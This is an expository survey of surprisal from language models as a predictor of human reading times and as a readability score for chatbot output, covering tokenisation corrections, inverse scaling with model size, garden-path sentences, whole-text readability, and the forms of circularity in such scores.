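# Language Model Surprisal as a Feature for Judging Language Models, and the Risk of Circularity

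## Surprisal, reading time and ways of scoring model output

Surprisal is a measure from information theory of how unexpected a word is in its context. Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, adopted it because readers tend to spend longer on words that are hard to predict. In an example from *Causality and signalling of garden-path sentences*, people read "shark" faster when a coast guard is warning about something seen in the water than when a zoo keeper is talking about lifespans.

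Researchers need a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to text, to compute surprisal. Language models now also write a lot of text, and researchers use surprisal and other predictors of reading effort built on language models to judge how easy that text is to read. One language model may therefore write an answer while another, perhaps closely related, estimates how hard people will find that answer to read.

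### From probabilities to bits

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and these probabilities sum to one. To generate text, the system picks a word from this distribution, appends it and repeats the calculation. Scoring existing text takes the same calculation without the picking: one looks up the probability of the word that actually came next. The surprisal of that word is

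surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is in base 2. A word that is certain has a surprisal of 0 bits, and each halving of the probability adds 1 bit, so a word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit and a word with probability 1/16 has a surprisal of 4 bits.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot why bread dough rises, and the answer begins "Yeast turns sugar into gas." The calculation below uses invented probabilities.

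| Word | Probability in context | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Yeast | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| turns | 1/64 | 6 bits |
| sugar | 1/16 | 4 bits |
| into | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| gas | 1/128 | 7 bits |

Probabilities multiply along a sentence, so surprisals add. The sentence's surprisals total 20 bits, so the model gave it a probability of about one in a million as a reply to that question. The mean is 4 bits per word. Perplexity is two to the power of the mean surprisal, here 2⁴ = 16. On average, the model's uncertainty at each step was equal to that of a choice among 16 equally likely words. Low perplexity means the text was predictable for the model. Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, call perplexity a core metric in training language models, a use unrelated to readers.

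These figures are specific to one model and one context. Without the question about dough, "Yeast" would be an unlikely first word, and its surprisal might be 15 bits instead of 2. A different model would give different probabilities throughout.

### From tokens to words

Most current models predict tokens, not words. A token is a string of characters that occurs often in text. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer word may take several. Strictly, perplexity averages surprisal over tokens, and the example above treats each word as one token. The obvious way to get the probability of a word with several tokens is to multiply the tokens' probabilities, which is equivalent to adding their surprisals in bits.

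This recipe is slightly wrong for a large family of models. The tokenisers of the GPT, Pythia and Mistral models attach the space between two words to the front of the second word, so the token for "mat" doesn't show whether the word ends there. Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, compare the sentences "I was a matron in France" and "I was a mat in France". "Matron" is the more likely word, but the tokeniser splits it into "mat" and "ron", so the recipe can never give it a higher probability than "mat". The probabilities of all words can also sum to more than one. If a model is certain that the next token is "mat" and that "ron" follows it, the recipe assigns both "mat" and "matron" a probability of 1.

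The surprisal left out of "mat" is added to the next word. Suppose the model gives the token "mat" a probability of 1/8, and then only a 1/16 chance that a new word begins, because "ron" is so likely to follow. The uncorrected calculation gives "mat" 3 bits and the next word, "in", with a probability of 1/64, 6 bits. Oh and Schuler correct this by moving the probability of each space to the word before it. They multiply a word's probability by the chance that a new word begins after it, and divide by the chance that a new word would begin where it does. If the other spaces are nearly certain, "mat" rises to 7 bits and "in" falls to 2, so the total is still 9.

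Pimentel and Meister independently derived the same correction and list several well-known reading studies that had used the uncorrected method. When they reran two earlier analyses with the correction, the conclusions held, but the measured quantities changed by statistically significant amounts. It is unclear whether the correction improves or worsens the fit to reading times. On the same two collections of reading data, Oh and Schuler found a worse fit, while Pimentel and Meister found a slightly better one. Oh and Schuler suspect that different control variables explain the disagreement.

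Giulianelli, DuSell and colleagues (2024), in *On the Proper Treatment of Tokenization in Psycholinguistics*, object to the terms of the debate. They point out that a reader knows a space comes before a word just as well as that one follows it, and that eye-tracking researchers have traditionally counted the space before as part of the word. They propose summing over all the token sequences that could spell a given string to get probabilities for characters, then computing surprisal for whatever stretch of text the experimenter cares about. The exact sum takes a lot of computation, so they approximate it. Being able to choose the stretch of text sometimes helps. In one large dataset, the surprisal of a word's first three characters predicted whether readers would skip the word about twice as well as the surprisal of the whole word did.

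Much of this matters little for a score averaged over an entire answer, because the correction mostly moves bits between neighbours. The number of tokens does matter, because it changes the average. If another tokeniser cut the sentence about yeast into ten pieces instead of five and the total stayed at 20 bits, the mean would drop from 4 bits to 2 and the perplexity from 16 to 4. In *Modeling garden path effects without explicit hierarchical syntax*, van Schijndel and Linzen (2018) could not compare perplexities across their models for a related reason, which was that the models had different vocabularies.

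### Measuring how people read

In self-paced reading, a computer shows a sentence as a row of dashes. The participant presses a key to reveal the first word, and each further press reveals the next word and masks the previous one. The time between presses counts as the reading time for the visible word. The method is cheap and works online, but it is unnatural because participants can't look back at earlier words. Slowdowns also tend to appear after the word that causes them. *The effect of word predictability on reading time is logarithmic* (Smith and Levy, 2013) found that an unpredictable word slowed readers on the three words after it and hardly at all on the word itself. Researchers call this spillover, and they account for it by including the properties of earlier words in their statistical analyses.

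In eye tracking, a camera follows people's gaze while they read normally. Their eyes rest on a spot for about a fifth of a second (a fixation) and then jump (a saccade), usually forwards. Berzak, Malmaud and colleagues (2025) recorded 360 native English speakers reading newspaper articles for *OneStop*. The table gives the averages for ordinary reading; the two durations exclude words the reader never fixated.

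| Measure | What it records | Average |
|---|---|---|
| First-pass time | Time from first entering a word to first leaving it, on the first pass through the text | 218 ms |
| Total reading time | Sum of all fixations on the word, including later returns | 307 ms |
| First-pass skips | Share of words passed over on the first pass | 55% |
| Skips overall | Share of words never fixated at all | 36% |
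| Regressions | Share of saccades that go backwards | 23% |

Readers thus returned to about a third of the words they had initially skipped. The regression rate is slightly above the 10% to 20% that Wilcox gives as typical in *Going Beyond “Humanlike”*.

First-pass time reflects the early stages of recognising a word, while total reading time also includes rereading, so a text can seem easy by one measure and hard by the other. Neither measures understanding. Berzak and colleagues tested comprehension after every paragraph and found no significant relationship between how fast participants read and how well they answered.

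### Surprisal theory and the linear link

The linguist John Hale proposed in 2001 that the difficulty of a word grows with its surprisal. Hale computed the probabilities from an explicit grammar and showed, for a small fragment of English, that surprisal rises sharply where readers have trouble with a garden-path sentence, whose opening suggests the wrong analysis. Levy (2008) kept the principle but stayed largely neutral about the grammar, making difficulty depend on the reader's expectation about the next word, however the reader arrives at it. Levy (2011) states the resulting claim, called surprisal theory, as follows: effort is proportional to the logarithm of one over the word's probability in context.

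Researchers test it with a regression of this form:

reading time = baseline + slope × surprisal + controls + noise

The controls usually include the word's length, its frequency in the language, and the same properties of the word or words before it. Short, common words also tend to be predictable, so without these controls the analysis would attribute some effects of length and frequency to surprisal.

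If reading time rises linearly with surprisal, it is logarithmic in probability, so a drop in a word's probability from 1/2 to 1/4 should slow the reader by as much as a drop from 1/1,000 to 1/2,000. Smith and Levy explain why this might happen. Suppose that readers process a word in many small fragments, and that each fragment takes longer the less predictable it is. The fragments' times add, their probabilities multiply, and the logarithm turns products into sums. Smith and Levy prove that as the fragments get finer, almost any relationship between a fragment's probability and its processing time produces a nearly logarithmic curve for the whole word. If readers instead predicted one particular word and lost a fixed amount of time whenever they were wrong, reading time would fall linearly with raw probability, and differences in probability among rare words would hardly affect it. Smith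 and Levy's reading data showed the logarithmic curve. *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* (Shain, Meister and colleagues, 2024) reports the same curve in a much larger collection of data.

In *Single-Stage Prediction Models Do Not Explain the Magnitude of Syntactic Disambiguation Difficulty*, van Schijndel and Linzen (2021) put the slope Smith and Levy found for self-paced reading at about 4 milliseconds per bit. The slope varies across studies and reading measures. Using surprisal from GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, Berzak and colleagues report 2.3 milliseconds per bit for the time from when the eyes first enter a word to when they first leave it, and 6.7 for total reading time.

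These slopes are small compared with the effect of word length, which matters when surprisal is used as a score. Suppose "converts" replaces "turns" in the answer about yeast, and the model gives it a probability of 1/8, so its surprisal is 3 bits instead of 6. If the other probabilities stay the same, the sentence's perplexity falls from 16 to about 10.6. At 6.7 milliseconds per bit, the change should save the reader 20 milliseconds. But in the same regression each additional letter adds 12.7 milliseconds to total reading time, so the three extra letters in "converts" add 38 milliseconds. "Converts" is also the rarer word. The full equation therefore predicts slower reading even though the perplexity has improved.

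Another gap between theory and practice is that surprisal theory concerns the probabilities a human reader implicitly assigns to the next word, which nobody has observed. Giulianelli and colleagues write this reader distribution as p_H and call it a hypothetical construct, and every study substitutes a language model for it. Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, argues that the theory depends entirely on which model is substituted. Cotterell shows that for practically any pattern of difficulty, one can construct a language model whose surprisal matches it, by making each word's probability shrink exponentially with its difficulty and then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. The claim that difficulty follows surprisal can therefore be falsified only once someone has specified the model and chosen it on grounds other than the reading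 times it is supposed to explain.

### Scoring a chatbot's answer

In the earlier example, someone asks a question about dough, and a developer wants the answers to be easy to read. The generator is the language model that wrote the answer. The scorer is the language model whose probabilities or internal representations are used to compute the score. It may be the generator itself, another model trained on similar data, or an unrelated model. The reader is the person who asked the question, and normally plays no part in the scoring.

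The simplest scorer computes the answer's mean surprisal and treats a low value as a sign that the text is easy to read. An eye-tracking predictor is a model trained on recorded eye movements to predict measures such as first-pass time for new text, and most are built from ordinary language models. With a model-as-judge, the developer gives a language model the answer and an instruction, such as to rate the answer's readability from 1 to 10 or to pick the clearer of two versions. A reward model is trained on human preferences between outputs to give any answer a single score. That score usually represents overall quality, of which ease of reading is at most one part, though a developer can feed predicted reading measures into the reward model.

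Any of these scores can be used to evaluate models, to choose among candidate answers, or as a training reward. In evaluation, the developer scores a thousand answers from each of two chatbots and reports which one writes more readably. A faulty score misleads whoever reads the report but doesn't change the answers. When the score is used to choose among candidates, the generator might draft ten answers to the question about dough, and the system shows only the one that scores best. If "converts" scores better than "turns", that difference can determine which answer the reader sees. When the score is a training reward, training adjusts the generator's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely, so "converts" may then appear in answers that were never scored.

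A scorer trained on much the same text as the generator may assign high probability to the generator's usual phrasing, whether or not people find that phrasing easy to read. A good readability score would then partly reflect how similar the two models are.

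## How well language model surprisal predicts human reading

Surprisal can indicate whether an answer is easy to read only to the extent that it predicts human reading difficulty. Researchers have tested this mostly on text that people wrote, such as news articles, stories and novels. Because a language model scored these texts but didn't write them, the results don't depend on any similarity between a model that writes and a model that scores.

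### Measuring predictive power

To measure how much surprisal adds to predictions of reading times, researchers fit two regressions. The baseline includes only controls, such as word length and frequency, and the second regression adds surprisal. They then calculate each regression's log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the observed reading times. The predictive power of surprisal is the gain in log-likelihood over the baseline.

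Suppose a reader spends 300 milliseconds on a word. The baseline predicts 250, the regression with surprisal predicts 260, and both assume that errors have a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds. The gain for this word is (50² − 40²) / (2 × 100²), or 0.045. Words whose predictions get worse subtract from the total. Adding any variable improves the fit to the data used for fitting, so careful researchers calculate the gain on reading times they did not use for fitting.

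Real gains are smaller because different readers take very different times to read the same word. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a largest gain of 2,642 over 348,105 observations, or less than 0.008 per observation. Because the total grows with the number of observations, researchers can use it to rank models on one set of reading data, but not to compare results across datasets.

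### Evidence from ordinary reading

Surprisal passes this test in most of the data researchers have tried. Some of the strongest support comes from Shain and colleagues' large collection of English reading data, in which reading time rose linearly with surprisal. Results in other languages are generally similar. Mandarin Chinese seemed to be an exception, because two studies, from 2023 and 2025, found no reliable contribution from surprisal.

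Zhu and colleagues contradicted earlier null results in October 2026. They trained five Chinese models with between 14 million and 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and tested them on three eye-tracking datasets with more than 570,000 observations of total reading time. Surprisal improved the fit to the reading data for every dataset, measure and model size, at all 40 stages of training they examined. They attribute the null results to small samples and to models with little Chinese in their training text. But the effect is weak. In one dataset, the plain correlation between surprisal and total reading time never exceeded 0.23, and for the first fixation on a word it never exceeded 0.04.

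### Larger models, worse fit

Early studies suggested that surprisal would predict reading times better as language models improved. In 2018, Goodkind and Bicknell compared n-gram models, which count short word sequences, with small neural networks. The lower a model's perplexity, the better its surprisal predicted reading times. Other groups found the same over the next three years.

In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (2023), Oh and Schuler found the opposite. They tested 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, ranging from 124 million to 66 billion parameters. Their data came from 181 people who read stories in a self-paced reading task and 10 people whose eye movements were tracked as they read newspaper editorials. In every family, each larger model predicted reading times worse than the next smaller one. The baseline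 left out word frequency, but the GPT-2 models had ranked in the same order in an earlier analysis that included it.

These results are compatible with the earlier ones. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026), an opinion article, plots a wide range of models, at different stages of training, against the same two datasets. As next-word prediction improves, the fit to reading times first rises and then falls, and the early studies had covered only the rise. Another analysis, by Oh and Schuler, put the peak at about two billion tokens of training text. Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, was trained on as many as 15 trillion tokens. On this evidence, any recent large model is far past the peak.

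Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, tested whether the large models had already seen the test passages, many of which are online. They searched two large bodies of training text for the longest string of tokens shared with each passage in five reading datasets. Only one dataset, Provo, had passages that appeared in full, and most of those appeared fewer than ten times among billions of tokens. The search detected only exact matches, so it would have missed paraphrases.

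Oh and colleagues also trained three small models, the largest with 162 million parameters, on text that never shared more than 11 consecutive tokens with any test passage. The larger models still fit human reading worse on all five datasets. When the models were then trained on the test passages, the fit dropped most for the larger ones. Leaked text would therefore exaggerate the decline in fit with model size, but it isn't the cause. The experiment also shows that a scoring model's prior exposure to a text can lower the text's surprisal without making the text any easier for a new reader.

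### Why the fit declines

The larger the model Oh and Schuler took surprisal from, the more their regressions underpredicted reading times for nouns and adjectives, particularly names. The regressions offset this by overpredicting reading times for function words such as modal verbs and conjunctions.

Oh and Linzen illustrate the problem with the sentence opening "Elvis Presley was born in the city of". A model that has stored the fact will give "Tupelo" a high probability, but many readers never knew it or have forgotten it. If the model's probability is 1/2 and the reader's implicit probability is 1/512, the model's surprisal is 8 bits too low. Oh and Linzen estimate that an English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, far fewer than a large model trains on. Models also forget less of what they train on.

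Oh and Linzen give short-term memory as a second reason. Most current models are transformers, neural networks that can directly access every earlier word in their context, with no decay over time. If a novel names a minor character and brings him back thousands of words later, the model can retrieve the name exactly. When a passage repeats within a text, models assign its words probabilities close to one, while people speed up much less than perfect recall would allow. Several studies have improved the fit to reading times by restricting a model's access to earlier words. Oh and Linzen still call the evidence for both explanations preliminary, because most reading data come from natural texts that don't vary the demands on memory in a controlled way.

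*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) proposes a different cause, that eye movements in ordinary reading respond mainly to n-gram statistics, which are the frequencies of single words and short word sequences. A bigram probability, for example, uses only the previous word as context. The paper attributes this to how early the brain has to plan eye movements. The eyes usually leave a word within 250 milliseconds, and the brain has to plan that movement more than 100 milliseconds in advance. By then the reader has identified the previous word but may not have worked its meaning into the sentence.

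During training, language models first match the frequencies of single words, then of pairs, then of longer sequences, before they pick up more complex patterns. Michaelov and Levy measured how closely models' surprisal correlated with bigram surprisal and with reading times at successive stages of training. The two correlations rose and fell together. For the Pythia models and first-pass reading times in the Provo corpus, the correlation between them was 0.993.

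Michaelov and Levy got that figure by correlating surprisal directly with average reading times, without controlling for word length or frequency. Frequency is the simplest n-gram statistic, so some of the pattern may come from people reading common words faster and have little to do with prediction. They cite work by Opedal and colleagues in which frequency accounted for much of the apparent effect of surprisal.

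### Exceptions to the decline

The Chinese data complicate all of these explanations. The table gives the gain in log-likelihood for total reading time, averaged over the later part of training. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Text | 14M parameters | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
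| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

For the novel, larger models predicted human reading better across all sizes. For the news, they did so only up to a certain size, and for the encyclopedia-style passages, the largest model lost most of its predictive power. The models shared the same training text and design, so neither can explain the contrast between the texts.

N-grams alone also can't explain why the fit to total reading times declined more on the news than on the novel. Zhu and colleagues found that, as training went on, the correlation between their largest model's surprisal and three-word statistics fell by 0.19 on both texts. But the fit ended 3% below its peak on the novel and 24% below its peak on the news. Genre may contribute, but it can't fully explain the difference either. The novel is a translation of Agatha Christie's *The Mysterious Affair at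 Styles*, and Oh and colleagues had found the usual decline among people reading that book in English.

Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, object more generally that the comparisons use only a model's final output. A transformer processes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's result is converted into word probabilities. Kuribayashi and colleagues applied the same conversion to the earlier layers of 21 models, which gave them a surprisal value at every depth. On the newspaper editorials that Oh and Schuler had used, layers between a fifth and two-fifths of the way up gave an average gain 70% larger than the last fifth of layers did, and on the stories the gain was more than three times as large. When they took the best layer of each model, larger models generally fit at least as well as smaller ones.

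Picking the best layer after seeing the reading data favors large models, which have more layers to choose from. But the result doesn't depend on just a few layers. In models with at least a billion parameters, typically about 80% of the inner layers beat the best last-layer result from the same family. However, larger models still did worse than smaller ones on one dataset in which people chose between two possible next words, and in several of the 13 languages that Kuribayashi and colleagues tested.

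The finding doesn't strengthen the case for ordinary surprisal scores, because surprisal and perplexity normally come from the last layer. A developer who wanted a layer that better predicts reading would have to choose it using reading data. Cotterell argues that one can construct a model to match almost any pattern of difficulty, which is a reason to be wary of such choices. The better-fitting early layers also produce surprisal that resembles bigram surprisal, which is consistent with Michaelov and Levy's account of what readers respond to.

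The models in these experiments are mostly base models, trained only to predict text. Chatbots also get instruction tuning, which trains them to follow requests. Kuribayashi and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which instruction tuning had opposite effects on the fit to brain recordings and the fit to reading behaviour. Judging by the title of one of them, *Instruction-tuning aligns LLMs to the human brain* by Aw and colleagues, the fit to brain recordings improved, so the fit to reading behaviour presumably got worse. A chatbot's own probabilities may therefore predict reading times less well than those of its base model.

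### The cost of a misreading

Surprisal can predict how people read ordinary text reasonably well and still make large errors on unusual sentences. In "The girl fed the lamb was upset because she asked for beef," most readers assume at first that the girl is feeding a lamb. When they reach "was," they discover that someone had fed lamb to the girl. Adding "who was" before "fed" prevents the mistake, so that version serves as a control.

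*Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) describes the size of the problem using a self-paced reading experiment with 2,000 participants by Huang and colleagues. Participants took over 300 milliseconds longer to read "was" and the next two words in sentences like this one than in the control version. GPT-2's surprisal for the same words rose by about 4 bits. In ordinary sentences, each bit of surprisal corresponded to roughly 2 milliseconds of reading time, so this rise predicts a delay of about 8 milliseconds.

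Surprisal may underpredict reading delays because language models can consider several analyses of a sentence at once, while people commit to one. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen tested this with models that build explicit grammatical analyses, which let them set the number of analyses anywhere from 1 to 1,000. Fewer analyses produced larger predicted delays, but the predictions were still far too small, even when the researchers removed the correct analysis from the model's options.

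Eye tracking shows more clearly where surprisal falls short, because it separates trials in which readers continue from trials in which they go back. Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, recorded the eye movements of 368 people reading six kinds of difficult sentence, mixed with ordinary sentences from news and fiction. They computed 409 sets of surprisal estimates from models of many designs and sizes. For each set, they fitted the relation between surprisal and reading on the ordinary sentences only, then used it to predict how people read the difficult ones. If surprisal fully explains difficulty, the same relation should hold for both.

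The table compares ambiguous sentences with their controls at the word that resolves the ambiguity, averaged over three kinds of garden-path sentence.

| Measure | Increase in readers | Closest prediction from surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the word when the reader then moves forwards | 17 ms | 12 ms |
| Time on the word when the reader then goes back | 51 ms | 6 ms |
| Rate of going back | 92% | 8% |
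| Time until moving past the word, after going back | 313 ms | 29 ms |

Surprisal predicted the delay to roughly within the precision of the measurements when readers kept moving forwards, but it failed to predict most of the delay when they went back to earlier words. The gap was wider at the next word, where the time readers took to move past it increased by 584 milliseconds and the predicted increase was 29. Models with more parameters and more training data predicted smaller garden-path effects, so using a stronger model makes the underestimate worse.

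A different curve relating surprisal to reading time wouldn't help either, because any such curve predicts the same time for words of equal surprisal. Timkey and colleagues compared such words in garden-path and ordinary sentences. For words of 12 to 15 bits, readers who went back from the following word took an average of 1,840 milliseconds to get past that following word in garden-path sentences and 802 in ordinary ones.

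Oh and Linzen suggest that language models may predict such mild difficulty in these sentences because their memory is better than people's. The eye-tracking data make this less likely, because if the models' expectations were very different from readers', the difference should have appeared in forward reading too. Timkey and colleagues conclude that surprisal captures the routine part of reading, and that detecting and repairing a misreading adds a separate difficulty.

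A score that averages surprisal over a text barely reflects the effort of reinterpreting a garden-path sentence. In a 100-word answer, one such sentence that adds 4 bits would raise the mean by 0.04 bits per word. Replacing a single word with a less common synonym could easily raise it as much without sending the reader back to the start of the sentence.

### From words to whole texts

Most of the evidence so far concerns individual words, but someone judging a chatbot's answers needs to know whether one text is easier to read than another. Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* with 638 adults, 360 of them native English speakers. The participants read paragraphs from 30 *Guardian* articles, in either the original or a version simplified by language teachers. On average, 106 people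 read each version of each paragraph.

Comparing the original and simplified versions of the same paragraph matters because texts on different subjects differ in much more than style. For each paragraph, Gruteke Klein and colleagues calculated how much simplification changed people's eye movements and how much it changed a readability score. A good score should change most where simplification eased reading the most, so they graded each scoring method by the correlation between the two changes.

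They graded 20 existing methods this way, including two commercial systems for schools and traditional formulas such as Flesch Reading Ease, which uses the lengths of words and sentences. They also prompted six language models, among them GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, to assign each text a school grade or a score from 1 to 100. Most of these methods correlated weakly with the change in reading, and many of the correlations were not statistically significant. Newer methods did no better than older ones. Mean surprisal, word length, word frequency and a language model's average uncertainty about the next word tended to do best overall. The pattern was similar for native and non-native speakers, and for people reading to understand the text or to find a particular answer.

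The comparison favours surprisal in one respect, because it judges each method by how well it predicts eye movements. Most of the traditional formulas came from comprehension tests, and the prompts asked the language models for a grade or a rating of difficulty, not a reading time. The results show that the formulas and prompts are poor measures of effort during reading, but not that they fail to predict who will understand a text.

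Perplexity predicted the reading of whole passages fairly well, but less well than mean surprisal, probably because perplexity is the exponential of mean surprisal, which distorts the scale. A drop in mean surprisal from 6 bits to 5 lowers perplexity by 32, while a drop from 4 bits to 3 lowers it by only 8. If reading time is linear in surprisal, both drops reduce it by the same amount.

Even the best predictor accounts for only part of the reading time that simplification saves. Simplification lowered mean surprisal from 5.01 to 4.77 bits per word and saved native speakers 12 milliseconds of total reading time per word. At the 6.7 milliseconds per bit that Berzak and colleagues report for the native speakers in this dataset, the drop in surprisal should save less than 2 milliseconds. The average word also became 0.19 letters shorter, which should save another 2.4. Together, these two changes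 leave most of the saving unexplained. This estimate is rough because it ignores effects that spill over from earlier words and uses a rate that Berzak and colleagues obtained with a different language model.

Gruteke Klein and colleagues took these surprisal values from the smallest Pythia model in the comparison, with 70 million parameters, because earlier work had shown that it predicts reading times well. They repeated the analysis with 31 other models of up to 13 billion parameters. When they compared texts on different subjects, models with lower perplexity again predicted reading much less well. When they compared two versions of the same text, this decline was less than half as steep for total reading time and not significant for backward eye movements. The choice of model therefore matters less when the texts have the same content, as two drafts of one answer might. But all the models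 tested were far smaller than today's leading systems, and the simplified texts were written by language teachers rather than language models.

On human-written text, surprisal can help estimate which of two versions will take adults less effort to read, on average. But they may not understand the easier version better. Gruteke Klein and colleagues cite several studies in which native speakers found one version substantially easier to read but scored almost the same on comprehension questions about both.

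Surprisal also doesn't measure whether a text is true or useful. A small model that hasn't learned Elvis Presley's birthplace might well assign "Memphis" a higher probability than "Tupelo", so the false sentence would get the better score. Many readers might also read it faster. Cutting an unfamiliar but necessary warning from instructions could lower their mean surprisal and save reading time but leave the reader worse off.

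## What makes a surprisal score circular and when that biases it

People who call a surprisal score circular may mean one of three things. The first is that surprisal theory can fit any reading data, which makes it unfalsifiable. The second is that a researcher chose the scorer using the same reading times later used to validate it, which is called double dipping. The third is that the scorer and the generator share statistics that readers lack. The word "circularity" fits the third problem best, because only shared statistics can bias a score toward machine-written text in particular.

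### Unfalsifiability

Surprisal theory leaves two things open that Cotterell's argument exploits: which language model supplies the surprisal, and a baseline difficulty that may vary with the context. Take any non-negative measure of difficulty d and define a model by

q(word | context) = 2^(−d(word | context)) / Z(context)

where Z is the sum of 2^(−d) over every possible next word. The surprisal of a word under this model is d + log₂ Z. Since Z is the same for all the words that could come next, it disappears into the baseline, and surprisal matches difficulty exactly.

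Suppose that after "Yeast turns sugar into", a reader finds "gas" hardest (3 units of difficulty), "alcohol" easier (2) and "xylophones" easiest (1). If these are the only options, Z is 0.875 and the model gives the three words probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Their surprisals are 2.81, 1.81 and 0.81 bits, each 0.19 below the reader's difficulty. Surprisal theory can therefore fit even a reader who finds "xylophones" the easiest ending. The only technical condition is that the model must assign no probability to texts that never end. Cotterell shows that this condition holds if the difficulty of finishing a sentence has an upper limit, which is realistic because the extra time people take at the end of a sentence doesn't seem to grow with its length.

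Nobody proposes such a model. Cotterell is criticizing how researchers choose models in practice. Hale justified using a grammar by arguing that people apply grammatical rules directly to process sentences. Later researchers used whichever neural networks were current, mostly without arguing that these resemble human readers.

According to Cotterell, the theory was still testable because of an unstated assumption. Researchers treated the corpus distribution, p_C, as the right model. p_C is the probabilities with which people produced the training texts, and it differs from the reader distribution, p_H, which is in the reader's head. Researchers can estimate p_C from text alone, so equating the two implied that models closer to p_C should predict reading better, which reading times could contradict. The worse fit of larger models contradicts this prediction, unless even the largest models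 are still far from p_C, or web text is the wrong corpus and everyday conversation would be better. Cotterell acknowledges both possibilities.

As a remedy, Cotterell proposes choosing the model using facts about human cognition, such as limits on memory, that don't come from reading times. Futrell and colleagues proposed lossy-context surprisal, in which the model predicts each word from a degraded memory of the earlier words. Hahn and colleagues worked out which words such a memory should keep if its capacity is fixed and its purpose is prediction, and three experiments confirmed what this implied about sentences with nested clauses. The underlying probabilities still came from GPT-2, so Cotterell counts this as a partial solution. Another option is to train models only on the amount and kind of language that a child hears, but it isn't obvious that this early exposure determines how adults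 read.

A defender of surprisal theory could reply that p_C was a principled choice because an ideal predictor would learn the statistics of the surrounding language. On this view, large models fit poorly only because people have limited memory and attention. Cotterell accepts this reply, provided that researchers specify those limits independently. Otherwise they can attribute any mismatch to some limit after the fact, and they are as free to choose the limits as they were to choose the model.

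A defender could also argue, following the philosopher Imre Lakatos, that no theory can be tested on its own. Newton's F = ma also fits any observation if you can choose the forces afterwards. Cotterell answers that physicists fix their force laws in advance and then apply them to new cases. Astronomers predicted Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and then found it. The same reasoning applied to Mercury led them to predict a planet, Vulcan, that doesn't exist. In Cotterell's view, adjusting the language model whenever surprisal fails is more like the search for Vulcan.

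Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, made this kind of adjustment by fine-tuning GPT-2 on self-paced reading times for garden-path sentences. They then tested it on sentences with different verbs. At the word after the one that resolves the ambiguity, the smallest GPT-2 had predicted 7% to 19% of the human slowdown, depending on the type of sentence. After fine-tuning, it predicted 73% to 83%, and it also fit ordinary reading better in three other datasets. This weakens the argument that, because every existing model fails on garden-path sentences, they must involve more than surprisal. But self-paced reading doesn't let people go back to earlier words, and the largest shortfall in the eye-tracking data came when people did go back.

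The method couldn't fully fit one difference in reading times. People read "attacked" more slowly in "The reporter that the senator attacked" than in "The reporter that attacked the senator", and most researchers attribute this to memory, not prediction. After training on such sentences, the best model captured only 22% of the difference, and in most cases the fit to ordinary reading got worse. Yoshida and colleagues leave open whether more data would remove this limit. To make the theory falsifiable, they suggest restricting how researchers may train the model, for example by limiting it to about as much text as a person encounters, or requiring evidence that the brain represents the competing analyses of a sentence and their probabilities.

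A scorer that predicts how long new people take to read new texts is useful to a developer who wants readable answers, even if surprisal theory is unfalsifiable. But the developer can't cite the theory as a reason to trust an untested scorer, because the theory doesn't specify which language model to use.

### Double dipping

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a guide for authors and reviewers of scientific papers, describes double dipping as using the same data first to characterise the variables and then to draw conclusions about them. Here the variable is the scorer. If 30 models predict reading equally well and their measured fits differ only because of independent noise, the model with the best measured fit will look, on average, about two standard deviations of that noise better than it is.

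Gruteke Klein, Meiri and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times in Information Seeking*, compared how well surprisal from 30 models fit the eye movements of 360 native speakers. They then used the best model, Pythia with 70 million parameters, for their main analysis of the same eye movements. They disclosed this and repeated the analysis with the other 29 models, with largely similar results. The 2026 comparison of readability measures used the same small model, and its readers included the same 360 people. Surprisal therefore had a slight advantage over the traditional formulas, which nobody had selected for their fit to these people.

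Circularity is a greater concern when the scorer is trained on reading times. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues, 2024) adjusted GPT-2 so that its surprisal would better predict how long people looked at each word. The study used three collections of eye-tracking data and held back 40% of each for testing. The table gives the percentage by which training increased the predictive power of the large version of GPT-2.

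| Training data | Tested on Dundee | Tested on Provo | Tested on ZuCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dundee (newspaper articles) | 55% | 31% | 37% |
| Provo (fiction and non-fiction) | 23% | 45% | 15% |
| ZuCo (Wikipedia and film reviews) | 9% | 2% | 81% |

The gain on each test set is largest when the training data came from the same collection. A developer who saw only the 81% for ZuCo would badly overestimate how much the training helps elsewhere. Even the other figures are somewhat optimistic, because each is the highest value reached on the test data during training. Kiegeland and colleagues also note that they had no reading times for text written by language models, so none of these figures shows how well the trained scorer would work on a chatbot's answers.

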